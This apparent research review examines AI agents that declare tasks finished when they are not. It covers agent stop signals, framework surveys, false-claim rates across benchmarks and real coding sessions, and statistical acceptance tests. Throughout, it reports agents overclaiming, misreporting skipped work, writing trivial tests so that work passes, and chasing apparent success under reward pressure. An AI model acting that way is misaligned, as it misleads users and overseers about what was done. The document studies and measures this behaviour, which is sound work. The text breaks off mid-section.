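# When AI agents declare tasks finished before the outcome is verified, and how sequential trial statistics can govern stopping and acceptance

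## How an agent's task ends, and what can be wrong when it does

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, through tools that act on things outside the model, such as files, a web browser or a company's customer records. People give agents work such as repairing software, reviewing documents and answering customers who want a refund. When an agent stops working, it usually sends a message or signal, called a *completion claim*, that the task is finished. If the required outcome has not been achieved, this is a *false completion claim*, but the person or program overseeing the agent may accept it anyway. Deciding when to accept a claim is partly a statistical problem, because the evidence at that moment is nearly always incomplete. Medical statisticians have long worked on the similar problem of when to stop a clinical trial whose results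 are still coming in.

### The loop and its stop signals

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by writing a program, called a harness or runtime, that sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model's reply can contain a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "open this file". The program executes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies again. Each pass is called a turn. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes an agent as an application that plans its own steps and calls tools to complete a task.

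Anthropic's documentation of the agent loop uses the example of a request to fix failing software tests. In the first turn, the model calls for a test run, which shows three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the fourth, it announces the fix in plain text. Because this reply contains no tool call, the program ends the loop and returns the text to the user as the result. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives the same rule for OpenAI's toolkit. The rule is useful because it works for any task, but it does not depend on whether the tests pass. The loop would also have ended if the model had announced the fix right after reading the files.

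Some harnesses have a more deliberate signal, a tool used only to declare the task finished. *The agent loop* describes two events in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, one that always fires when the loop ends and another that fires only if the model has called the completion tool. When Copilot runs unattended and the loop ends without that call, the program inserts a message telling the model that it has not yet marked the task complete and should carry on. The message also warns against making the call while errors or open steps remain, but this is only an instruction, and a call that comes too early still ends the run.

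Limits on turns, time or money end a run whatever state the work is in. They guard against the opposite failure, a loop that never ends, which *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the run before the edit. The user then receives an error code and no final message, so a run that hits its limit normally ends without a claim that the task is complete.

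The surrounding program can also test a condition. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a loop in production have several independent exits: a verifier's confirmation that the goal holds, caps on steps and budget, a check for lack of progress (for example, the last three outputs are identical), and a stop for errors that retrying can't fix, such as missing credentials. Only the verifier's confirmation counts as success, and its reliability depends on the evidence available to the verifier. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can set a goal, and after each turn a second, smaller model judges from the conversation whether the goal holds. According to Anthropic, this evaluator runs no commands and opens no files. A goal such as "all tests pass" works because the test output appears in the conversation. If the first model never ran the tests, the evaluator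 can judge only from what that model wrote.

### Where seventeen frameworks get the signal

Many developers take the loop from a framework, a ready-made software library, instead of writing it themselves. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys seventeen widely used frameworks. It records what determines whether each framework's loop continues after a turn and where the signal for that decision comes from, and it supports each entry with a quotation from a primary source.

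| Source of the signal | What the program reads | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A marker in the text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| Model | A reply with no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| Model | A call to a "finish" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| Program | An event or condition in its own state | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
| Program | A step counter | Semantic Kernel |

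In ordinary use, 13 of the 17 frameworks stop on a signal that the model generates, and 3 stop on one that the framework's own code computes. Wang and colleagues left the last, CrewAI, unclassified because it documents a step limit but not how a normal run ends. Even when the program controls stopping, it may do so without using any information about the work. For example, Semantic Kernel's default cap of five iterations is a safeguard, and reaching it is no evidence that the task is finished.

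Wang and colleagues chose the seventeen by hand to cover the field, relied mostly on documentation, and warn that defaults change. The count is therefore a poor guide to what share of agents in use stop this way. The pattern exists because somebody must write a new program-side rule for each task, whereas the absence of a tool call is trivial to detect.

They also read the source code of five runtimes that ship inside finished products, including voice assistants and home automation, and all five check the structure of tool calls. In the coding agent OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task, although a separate "stuck" status exists. A run in which the model stops halfway to ask a question is therefore recorded the same way as one in which it did the job. The program then marks the task complete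 even though the model may never have claimed that it was. Liu (2026) argues more generally in *When May an Agent Stop?* that stop signals are easy to produce and weakly grounded, since a "done" marker or an approved checklist does not identify which observation supports which part of the answer.

### Three records of one refund

Suppose a customer asks for $80 back. The agent looks up the order and calls the refund tool, which returns a notice that a manager must approve the payment. The agent ends by telling the customer, "I have refunded $80 to your card," but the company's payments database contains no refund. The agent's actions, its report and the actual outcome are separate, and only the outcome helps the customer.

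Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run including its closing message, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its flight-booking example, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) opens with an airline agent that announced a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

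The *verified outcome* is the state of the world that the task required, established by something other than the agent's word. A *check* is anything that judges the agent's claim without establishing that outcome, such as a test suite, a second model acting as judge, or a person reading through the work. In Anthropic's sketch of how to grade a refund agent, one grader looks up whether the system lists the refund as processed, and another, a language model with a list of criteria, rates empathy and clarity. The message about the $80 could get very high ratings from the language model. Even the database lookup can fall short if the task was to get money to the customer and the bank later rejects the transfer.

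A closing message can also misstate the work rather than the result. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define an *overclaim* as a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as a claim to have read a file that it never opened. The definition does not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the delivered work is correct. For example, an agent might report that it compared the amount with the original receipt and then issued the refund. If the refund was issued but the transcript contains no comparison, the message is an overclaim even though the completion claim is true. If instead the refund tool returns a success code but the payment system silently drops the request, the agent's message matches its transcript but the completion claim is false.

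The $80 message is both an overclaim and a false completion claim, because the transcript itself contains the notice about approval. An overseer can detect an overclaim from the transcript alone, but may have to check the database to detect a false completion claim. When the task consists of doing the work, as in "read every file in this folder", the two faults largely coincide.

### Claims against outcomes

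Crossing the claim with the outcome gives four cells. The counts below belong to an invented batch of 100 tasks.

| | Outcome reached | Outcome not reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent claims "done"** | Verified success: 76 | False completion claim: 10 | 86 |
| **Agent does not claim "done"** | Unclaimed success: 4 | Honest failure: 10 | 14 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

*Honest failure* is Advani's term for runs in which the agent acknowledges that it could not do the task. The same cell includes runs that hit a limit and end in silence, although the label is a little generous for them. Unclaimed success is the least familiar of the four outcomes. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) score agents in simulated houses separately on the state of the room and on the final report. They describe an agent that turns on a lamp as instructed but then keeps moving about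 the house instead of stopping. A benchmark with a single success score may record that run the same way as one in which the agent never turned on the lamp.

The agent reported 10 of the 20 failures in the table as successes, a rate of 50%. The same 10 runs make up about 12% of the 86 completion claims. The first rate measures how often the agent claims success when it has failed. A person who has only a completion claim and wants to know how likely it is to be false would use the second.

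Now give the same agent harder tasks, so that it succeeds on only 40 of 100, and let its habits stay as they were. It still claims 95% of its successes, which makes 38, and 50% of its failures, which makes 30. The share of failures reported as successes has not moved, but 30 of the 68 completion claims are now false, or 44%. In general, let *s* be the share of tasks that reach their outcome, *c* the share of those that the agent claims as done, and *f* the share of failures that it claims as done. Then

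false share of completion claims = *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + *cs*].

Measured rates of false claims can differ simply because their denominators differ, so each rate should be reported with its denominator. Advani divides by the number of failures. Wang and colleagues define two rates of false completion reports. One divides by the number of points in a task at which they tested the model, and the other by the number of progress reports the model emitted, including reports that the task was still under way.

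### Acceptance as a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test is a way to decide, from incomplete data, whether to reject a default assumption, called the *null hypothesis*. In medicine, the null hypothesis is usually that a treatment makes no difference. For someone overseeing an agent, the prudent default is that the work is not done, so accepting the agent's claim that it has finished means rejecting the null hypothesis.

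Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a *type I error*, which here means *false acceptance*, or accepting unfinished work. Failing to reject a false one is a *type II error*, which here means sending finished work back. *Power* is the probability of avoiding a type II error, so here it is the probability that finished work is accepted. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the conventional error rates as 5% for type I and 20% for type II, which means a power of 80%. An overseer who believed every completion claim in the table would have a power of 95%, since 76 of the 80 finished tasks would be accepted, and a type I error rate of 50%. High power is not enough on its own, because a rule of accepting everything has a power of 100%.

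The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of seeing evidence at least as favourable as that observed. If an unfinished program has an independent 50% chance of passing each test, five passes out of five have a p-value of 1/32, about 3%, and an overseer using the conventional 5% threshold would accept the work. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true (here, that the work is unfinished), a misreading that *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* lists among the most common. That probability also depends on how often the agent succeeds, which is why it could rise from 12% to 44% in the invented batches while both error rates stayed the same.

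The figure of 1/32 assumes that the tests are independent and that unfinished work has a one-half chance of passing each one. Both assumptions are doubtful for agents' work. Tests of one program are seldom independent, since a fault that one test misses may be missed by similar tests too. The one-half chance is even more doubtful. *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* stresses that a null hypothesis has to imply a specific distribution for the evidence, but "the work is not done" covers both a program that crashes at once and a program with one subtle fault, which pass tests at very different rates. An overseer therefore needs data on how often unfinished work of the relevant kind passes the check being used.

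Selective reporting also makes results less reliable. Greenland and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that choosing which analyses to present by their p-values can produce small p-values even when the hypothesis being tested is correct. An agent does much the same when it reruns a flaky test until it passes and reports only the last run.

People running a clinical trial face the same decision when they examine its results before the planned end. They must either stop and act on the results or keep collecting data, without knowing whether the results reflect a real effect or luck. Each such *interim analysis* is another chance to reject a true null hypothesis, so statisticians set stopping boundaries, the values the evidence must cross, before the first analysis.

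## How often agents report unfinished work as finished

Published rates of false or misleading work reports range from 0.1% of coding sessions to 80% of incomplete file reviews. Much of this range comes from what researchers counted as a false report and what they divided that count by. Some used the number of failed runs, some used all the reports they sampled, and some used the number of user complaints. Agents also differ in how reliably they report their work.

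### Customer service and personal apps

Advani measured false completion claims in two sets of existing benchmark runs. The larger set comes from tau2-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. A program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 9,876 runs, of which 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

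Advani sorted the failures by searching each closing message for phrases that assert success, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit failure, such as "I cannot". In 616 failures (36%) the agent only asserted success, and in 753 (44%) it only admitted failure. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human labels matched the automatic ones in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases, but the sample excluded those 361 messages. If all 361 were false claims of success, the false-claim rate would rise from 36% to 56%. The measured rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, with the two Claude models at 30–35%.

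In the same data, agents claimed success in more than a third of their failures, but false claims were a much smaller share of all their completion claims. If the agents also claimed all 8,146 of their successes, they made 8,762 completion claims, of which 616, or about 7%, were false. If they left one success in twenty unclaimed, that share would rise only to 7.4%.

The smaller set comes from AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a status.

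That figure depends on which runs Advani excluded. Advani dropped two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani also excluded 1,042 runs from the other two designs because they ended without a status. Counting those runs as failures would lower the rate to about 49%. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now old.

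Using completion claims as the denominator changes the rate much less here than in tau2-bench. Agents in the two remaining designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and about 71% of those claims were false. The tau2-bench agents' false claims were a small minority because those agents succeeded in 82% of their runs, whereas the AppWorld agents succeeded in only about a quarter of the runs that ended with a status.

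### When the customer can check too

The tau2-bench average combines domains with very different rates. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% (15 of 442) in telecom tasks. Again assuming that agents claimed every success, false claims were roughly 11%, 12% and 0.4% of all completion claims in those domains.

Only the agent can change anything in the airline and retail tasks, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act and check whether the problem is gone. An agent that announces a telecom fix too early may therefore learn that it didn't work while it can still try something else or admit failure. Agents admitted failure in 79% of failed telecom runs, compared with 38% of failed airline runs and 28% of failed retail runs.

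Unclear messages can't explain the gap. They made up 18% of telecom failures, and even if all of them were false claims, the telecom rate would be 21%, less than half the airline rate. Differences between the tasks might explain it, since repairing a phone connection is unlike issuing a refund. Advani treats the customer's ability to check as a hypothesis for the gap, because customers have that ability in only one tau2-bench domain. A direct test would run the same retail tasks repeatedly and let customers check the result in half of the runs.

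### File reviews with a countable workload

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench from tasks in which a program can count how much of the work an agent did. Each of the five scenarios asks an agent to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief, such as a security audit of a billing service or a decision on whether to release a payments program. The files fit in each proprietary model's context window, so length alone did not prevent a full review. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. A judge model then compared the agent's report with a list of the files the agent had and had not opened.

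Twelve models completed 1,140 runs. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). They explicitly claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, so by their measure 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all reviews were misleading. Counting silence is reasonable because the prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. Explicit false claims, the category closest to false completion claims, make up 53% of incomplete reviews.

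| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

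The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 looks by far the most honest if only explicit claims count, but about average if silence counts too. The proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, so differences between them may come partly from that software.

To test whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents missed 58% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed a full review, compared with 32% in runs where they opened every file. They missed 77% in runs where they admitted a gap, but many of those runs came from a scenario about mathematical proofs, where the defects were especially hard to spot. The reports that admitted a gap were still more useful in one respect, because the reader knew that some material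 was unread.

Another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models tested delegation. The agent had to hand parts of the review to subagents (other agents it starts and directs) in half of the runs and work alone in the rest. Delegation cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 and raised the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. But among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose from 81% to 94%.

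Despite that rise, misleading reports fell from about 46% of all reviews without delegation to about 31% with it, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The average incomplete review lacked about 23% of its files without delegation and about 8% with it, and a smaller gap may be easier for the main agent to overlook.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and report that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. An agent asked to review ten files could well do much better.

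### Reports from real coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 work reports (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record of the session up to that point contradicted it or if it asserted more than the record established. Benchmark results can't show how often ordinary users receive false reports, because benchmark designers choose the tasks, so the study used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. The researchers sampled 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could.

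A long report has more chances to fail this test than a short one, so the failure rate per claim is lower than the rate per report. Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures for their detection software imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents had conceded after a user challenged them. The largest category, at 69%, was overstated success. It includes claims that everything was done when a required part was missing, that the work handled a situation it did not handle, and that a passing intermediate check proved the final result. Many unfaithful claims had nothing to do with whether the task was finished. Agents also misreported what they had observed (13%), gave faulty technical explanations (12%) or credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version (8%). Some claims fell into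 more than one category.

In two cases, agents reported success without verifying the outcome, although they had done real work and run real checks. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the main repository when the developer's request concerned a contributor's copy. The other reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that had tested the old version.

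Sorting out a disputed claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 turns and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of the messages from these exchanges, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions.

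Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a second study of SWE-chat, reports a far lower rate, with severe "overselling" in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions. Overselling means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, which is close to what Yang and colleagues measured. The rate is lower mostly because it counts only severe cases. Transluce's judge model labelled overselling as severe only if the conduct was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or the consequences were serious, such as putting an unverified change into live use. In one example that Transluce classes as overselling but not severe, an agent listed a menu link under "verified working" without being able to see the page.

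Transluce applied the same rubric to 3,627 of its own staff's sessions and found severe overselling in 0.1%. The eighteenfold difference must therefore come from the users, the tasks, the models or some mixture of them, and the data do not show which.

### Counting complaints

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They classed 22.58% of these episodes, or about 3,640, as inaccurate self-reporting. That is about 18 for every 100 sessions, although a single session can contain several.

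Even within one study, a problem's share of complaints can mislead readers about how often developers complain about it. Inaccurate self-reports made up 27% of episodes when agents ran from a command line and 20% when they ran inside a code editor. But developers objected more often overall in editors, with 0.132 episodes per turn against 0.051. Multiplying each share by its episode rate gives roughly 2.7 complaints about self-reports per 100 turns in editors and 1.4 on the command line.

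Complaints also miss every false report that nobody noticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses 163,487 Reddit posts to build a taxonomy of 23 ways in which agents fail people who delegate work to them. The agent misrepresented what it had done in 10.3% of the 6,623 failures described in the posts, and it stopped before the task was complete in 4.5%. Mittal and colleagues did not treat these shares as estimates of prevalence. Their survey of 73 experienced users supports that caution, because how often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many respondents had encountered it. Respondents also tended to rate the most serious failures as the hardest to notice, and they put misrepresented work among those.

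### What developers measure themselves

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release, and some now cover this behaviour. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, describes a test in which a model must summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

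On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the session the model has to summarise. In a file review, the model has to keep track of what it has not opened, and there may be nothing in the session to show that it skipped a file. A model could therefore become much better at reporting visible failures without becoming better at noticing its own omissions.

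Other disclosures are harder to compare with these rates. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. They also cite METR, which evaluates advanced models and has documented agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, but this refers to following instructions to assert things the model knows to be false, not to how it reports its own work.

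### Which rates can be compared

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message asserts success | Failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Closing message asserts success | Estimated completion claims | 7% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status field says "success" | Failed runs with a status | 76% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of full review, or silence about the gap | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
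| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of full review, or silence about the gap | All reviews | 55% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | Sessions | 1.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | Episodes of developer objection | 23% |
| Mittal and colleagues | Misrepresented execution | Failures described on Reddit | 10% |

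The 36% from tau2-bench and the 37% from SWE-chat are close only by coincidence, because they measure different things. Advani's 36% is the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success, while Yang and colleagues' 37% is the share of all reports, on finished or unfinished work, that contained at least one unsupported statement.

Multiplying the 37% by the 69% of disputed claims that overstated success also wouldn't show that a quarter of all reports do so, because the 69% covers only claims that a user noticed and an agent conceded. A false claim that a job is finished may be easier to catch than, say, a wrong explanation of why a program crashed. If so, overstated success would be more common among disputed claims than among unfaithful claims in general.

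The 36% in tau2-bench and the 76% in AppWorld come from different models, tasks and rules for excluding runs, so the gap does not show that agents writing code are less honest than agents talking to customers. Advani declines to make the comparison.

The studies of real sessions also share data. Tang and colleagues included 5,785 SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues took the disputed claims they studied from Tang and colleagues' annotations, and Transluce also used SWE-chat. All three therefore depend heavily on developers who chose to publish their logs, mostly early adopters working on public code.

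Comparisons between models are safest when the models attempted the same tasks, as in tau2-bench and OverclaimBench. Transluce warns against comparing models in its data because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Even on a shared benchmark, a rate per failure covers different tasks for each model, because strong models fail mainly on hard tasks and weak models also fail on easy ones. This can skew the comparison, since a task's difficulty can change how an agent reports the result.

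### Harder tasks and newer models

In AppWorld, agents were more likely to misreport a failure when the task was easier. They claimed success in 88.2% of failures at the lowest of three difficulty levels, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the highest. At the lowest level, agents made an average of 23 calls to the apps before falsely claiming success, compared with 37 before admitting failure. At the highest level, they made more calls before a false claim (51) than before admitting failure (34).

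Even so, completion claims are more likely to be false on hard tasks because agents fail more of them, as in the invented batches of 100 tasks. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and claim completion whenever they succeed. With Advani's rates for the lowest and highest levels, 37% of their completion claims would be false on easy tasks and 74% on hard ones.

Smyth and colleagues report that METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, which seems to contradict the AppWorld trend. However, cheating includes more than false claims after a failure, and a count of cheating over all attempts can rise simply because agents fail more often. In OverclaimBench, difficulty comes largely from the volume of reading, and small collections gave agents little to skip. But among agents that left a review incomplete, those that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed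 full coverage about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

The evidence on whether newer models report more honestly is also mixed. The rate on Anthropic's summary test fell sharply, from 65.2% to 4.6%, but on OverclaimBench the more capable Claude and GPT models were about as likely as the less capable ones in the same family to mislead the reader about an incomplete review. Tang and colleagues found that developers' objections to agents' work became less frequent per turn between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those objections. That growth was not statistically significant in either editors or the command line when they were analyzed separately, and false reports may still have become less common because objections fell overall.

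## Why agents stop early and say they are done

Researchers have proposed several causes of false completion claims. Training may reward agents for looking finished, or agents may have learned to work only in short runs. They may also test the wrong thing, overlook a visible failure or lose track of the task. These causes can combine in a single run, but they call for different remedies.

### Training that rewards looking finished

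Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, training will reward both.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency of models, across many kinds of task, to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other goals. Greenblatt suspects that this tendency is a patchwork of habits that scored well in training, mainly on tasks that are hard to check, rather than a deliberate plan.

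The evidence comes mostly from Greenblatt's work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the agents tended to skip difficult parts that were hard to verify, then send long lists of what they had done. Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they ran code the agent had not changed. Greenblatt warns that these tasks are unusually hard to check and that the problem is probably much smaller in closely supervised, routine programming.

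Smyth and colleagues also argue that an agent that reports success on an easy task has usually done the work, but as tasks get harder, finishing them takes more effort while claiming to have finished does not.

A small calculation shows the incentive to stop early. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 for work it accepts and 0 for work it rejects. It accepts all finished work and mistakenly accepts 40% of unfinished work. An agent with part of its task left can continue, which lowers its reward by 0.2, perhaps because training penalises long runs. It then finishes with probability *p* and claims success either way.

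| What the agent does | Expected reward, easy remainder (*p* = 0.9) | Expected reward, hard remainder (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Continues, then claims success | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Claims success now | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Admits the work is unfinished | 0 | 0 |

The agent earns the most reward on average by finishing the easy task and falsely claiming to have finished the hard one. If the agent's chance of finishing is *p*, the grader misses a share *m* of unfinished work, and continuing lowers the reward by *k*, then continuing earns more on average only when *p*(1 − *m*) > *k*. In this example, stopping earns more once the chance of finishing falls below about 33%. If the grader missed only 10% of unfinished work, that threshold would drop to 22%. The model need not calculate this, because training strengthens whichever behaviour earned more on average.

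Admitting failure earns nothing here, so a false claim has a higher expected reward whenever the grader misses some false claims. A reward of 0.5 for admitting failure would make honesty the better choice on the hard task, but the agent would still give up early, because continuing and admitting any failure is worth only 0.45. A penalty of 1 for each false claim the grader catches works better. Claiming success immediately is then worth −0.2, admitting failure immediately is worth 0, and continuing and then reporting honestly is worth 0.1. These comparisons assume that the agent can tell whether it has finished.

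Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a model received capability training but no safety training. During training, the model's honesty increasingly depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. Comparing stages of one model's training provides stronger evidence than observing finished products, because fewer things differ.

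Fu, who trains and evaluates coding agents, also reports agents that reasoned about which tests an evaluation would probably run, wrote a few easy tests, and declared the task done when those passed. Fu distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole, for example by rewriting a test so that it always passes. The agents Fu describes did just enough to pass the tests they expected, without tampering with the grader. Fu cites a similar case from Google DeepMind, in which an agent wrote a test that checked only whether an empty list produced an empty list, and then wrote a program that always returned an empty list.

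Smyth and colleagues point out that a model could make false claims even if no grader ever rewarded one. If the training tasks were all so easy that the model always did the work it reported, training never taught it to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The difference would appear only on harder tasks, a problem researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In that case, grading the same tasks more carefully would not help, and developers would need training tasks on which some attempts fail.

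Advani's AppWorld results count against the cost argument because agents misreported failures more often on easy tasks. Those agents may have believed they had finished, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

### Tests that check too little

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 tasks in which the agent had to get published research software running on a fresh machine. A hidden program then ran a short version of an experiment from the original paper. The models failed 181 of 255 runs. The agent chose to stop in 102 of those failures and ran out of time or steps in the rest.

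The agents also recorded a status in a summary file, where 60 of the 102 that stopped by choice wrote "success" and 32 wrote "partial". Of the 102, 86 had run a script, program or training command from the software. The other 16 had relied entirely on trivial checks, such as importing a library or printing a help message. DeployBench uses the term *self-validation drift* for an agent's habit of testing a different or weaker target than the task requires.

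In one example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the software for AdaLoRA, a parameter-efficient method for fine-tuning language models. It tested part of the software on a toy model, recorded success and stopped. The AdaLoRA paper's experiment fine-tunes a real language model and needs another library, which the agent had not installed because the toy test never used it.

The three strongest models chose to stop in 32 of their failed runs, and in all 32 they recorded success after running a substantive check. The two weakest models did this in only 28 of 70 such failures. A substantive check of the wrong target may leave an agent more confident than a trivial check would.

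The instructions also contributed to these results. Agents were told to run "a simple smoke test", a quick check that the software starts and runs, and not to run the paper's full experiments. An agent that wrote "success" may have meant only that its smoke test had passed. Some of the 60 false reports therefore reflect a mismatch between the instructions and the hidden program's requirements.

Training may also lead agents to choose weak tests. Greenblatt found that agents were reluctant to test whole systems even when asked, and suspects that training had associated failed tests with low rewards. Researchers could distinguish this from a misunderstanding of the target by telling agents in advance which experiment the software must run. An agent that had misunderstood would then test the software on that experiment, while one that avoids tests it might fail would still look for an easier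 test.

### Failures the agent has already seen

In robot tasks, the agent often has an image showing that it failed. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) operate simulated robot arms in 30 tasks, such as building a chain of dominoes or finding a fake coin with a balance. Reaching the goal did not end an episode, so the agent had to decide when it was done. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. Overall, 26.0% of Claude Code's completion claims and 21.8% of Codex's were false.

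Bai and colleagues then asked a fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra to judge each claim from the instructions and the last camera images that the agent had received before making it. They used the 23 tasks on which this judge could recognise success from those images. The judge rejected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, while accepting 95.4% and 98.7% of their true claims, respectively. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex).

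Poor vision can't explain most of Codex's false claims, since the judge used the same model. In the domino task, Codex wrote that a blue domino had fallen during handling but still reported the chain as built. The fresh judge concluded from the same image that the chain was broken. The judge had only one question to answer, whereas Codex had just carried out a long plan and may have judged success by whether it had completed the steps.

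Feedback on individual actions did little to help. Bai and colleagues added a check that told the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked. The share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16). It fell to 75.0% (15 of 20) when the program also retried failed actions, but only because failures rose from 16 to 20 of 60 episodes. Only 2 of 32 retries rescued a failed grasp. Even a reliable check of each action can miss a failed task, since a robot can place a domino correctly and knock it over later.

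### Losing track of progress

An agent might also claim completion because it has lost track of how much work is left. Wang and colleagues tested this on tau2-bench in *Unreliable Progress Bar*, the same paper that contains the survey of seventeen frameworks. They told agents to end each message to the customer with one of four labels, showing whether the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had acted but not finished, or had completed the task. The researchers worked out the correct label by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the environment.

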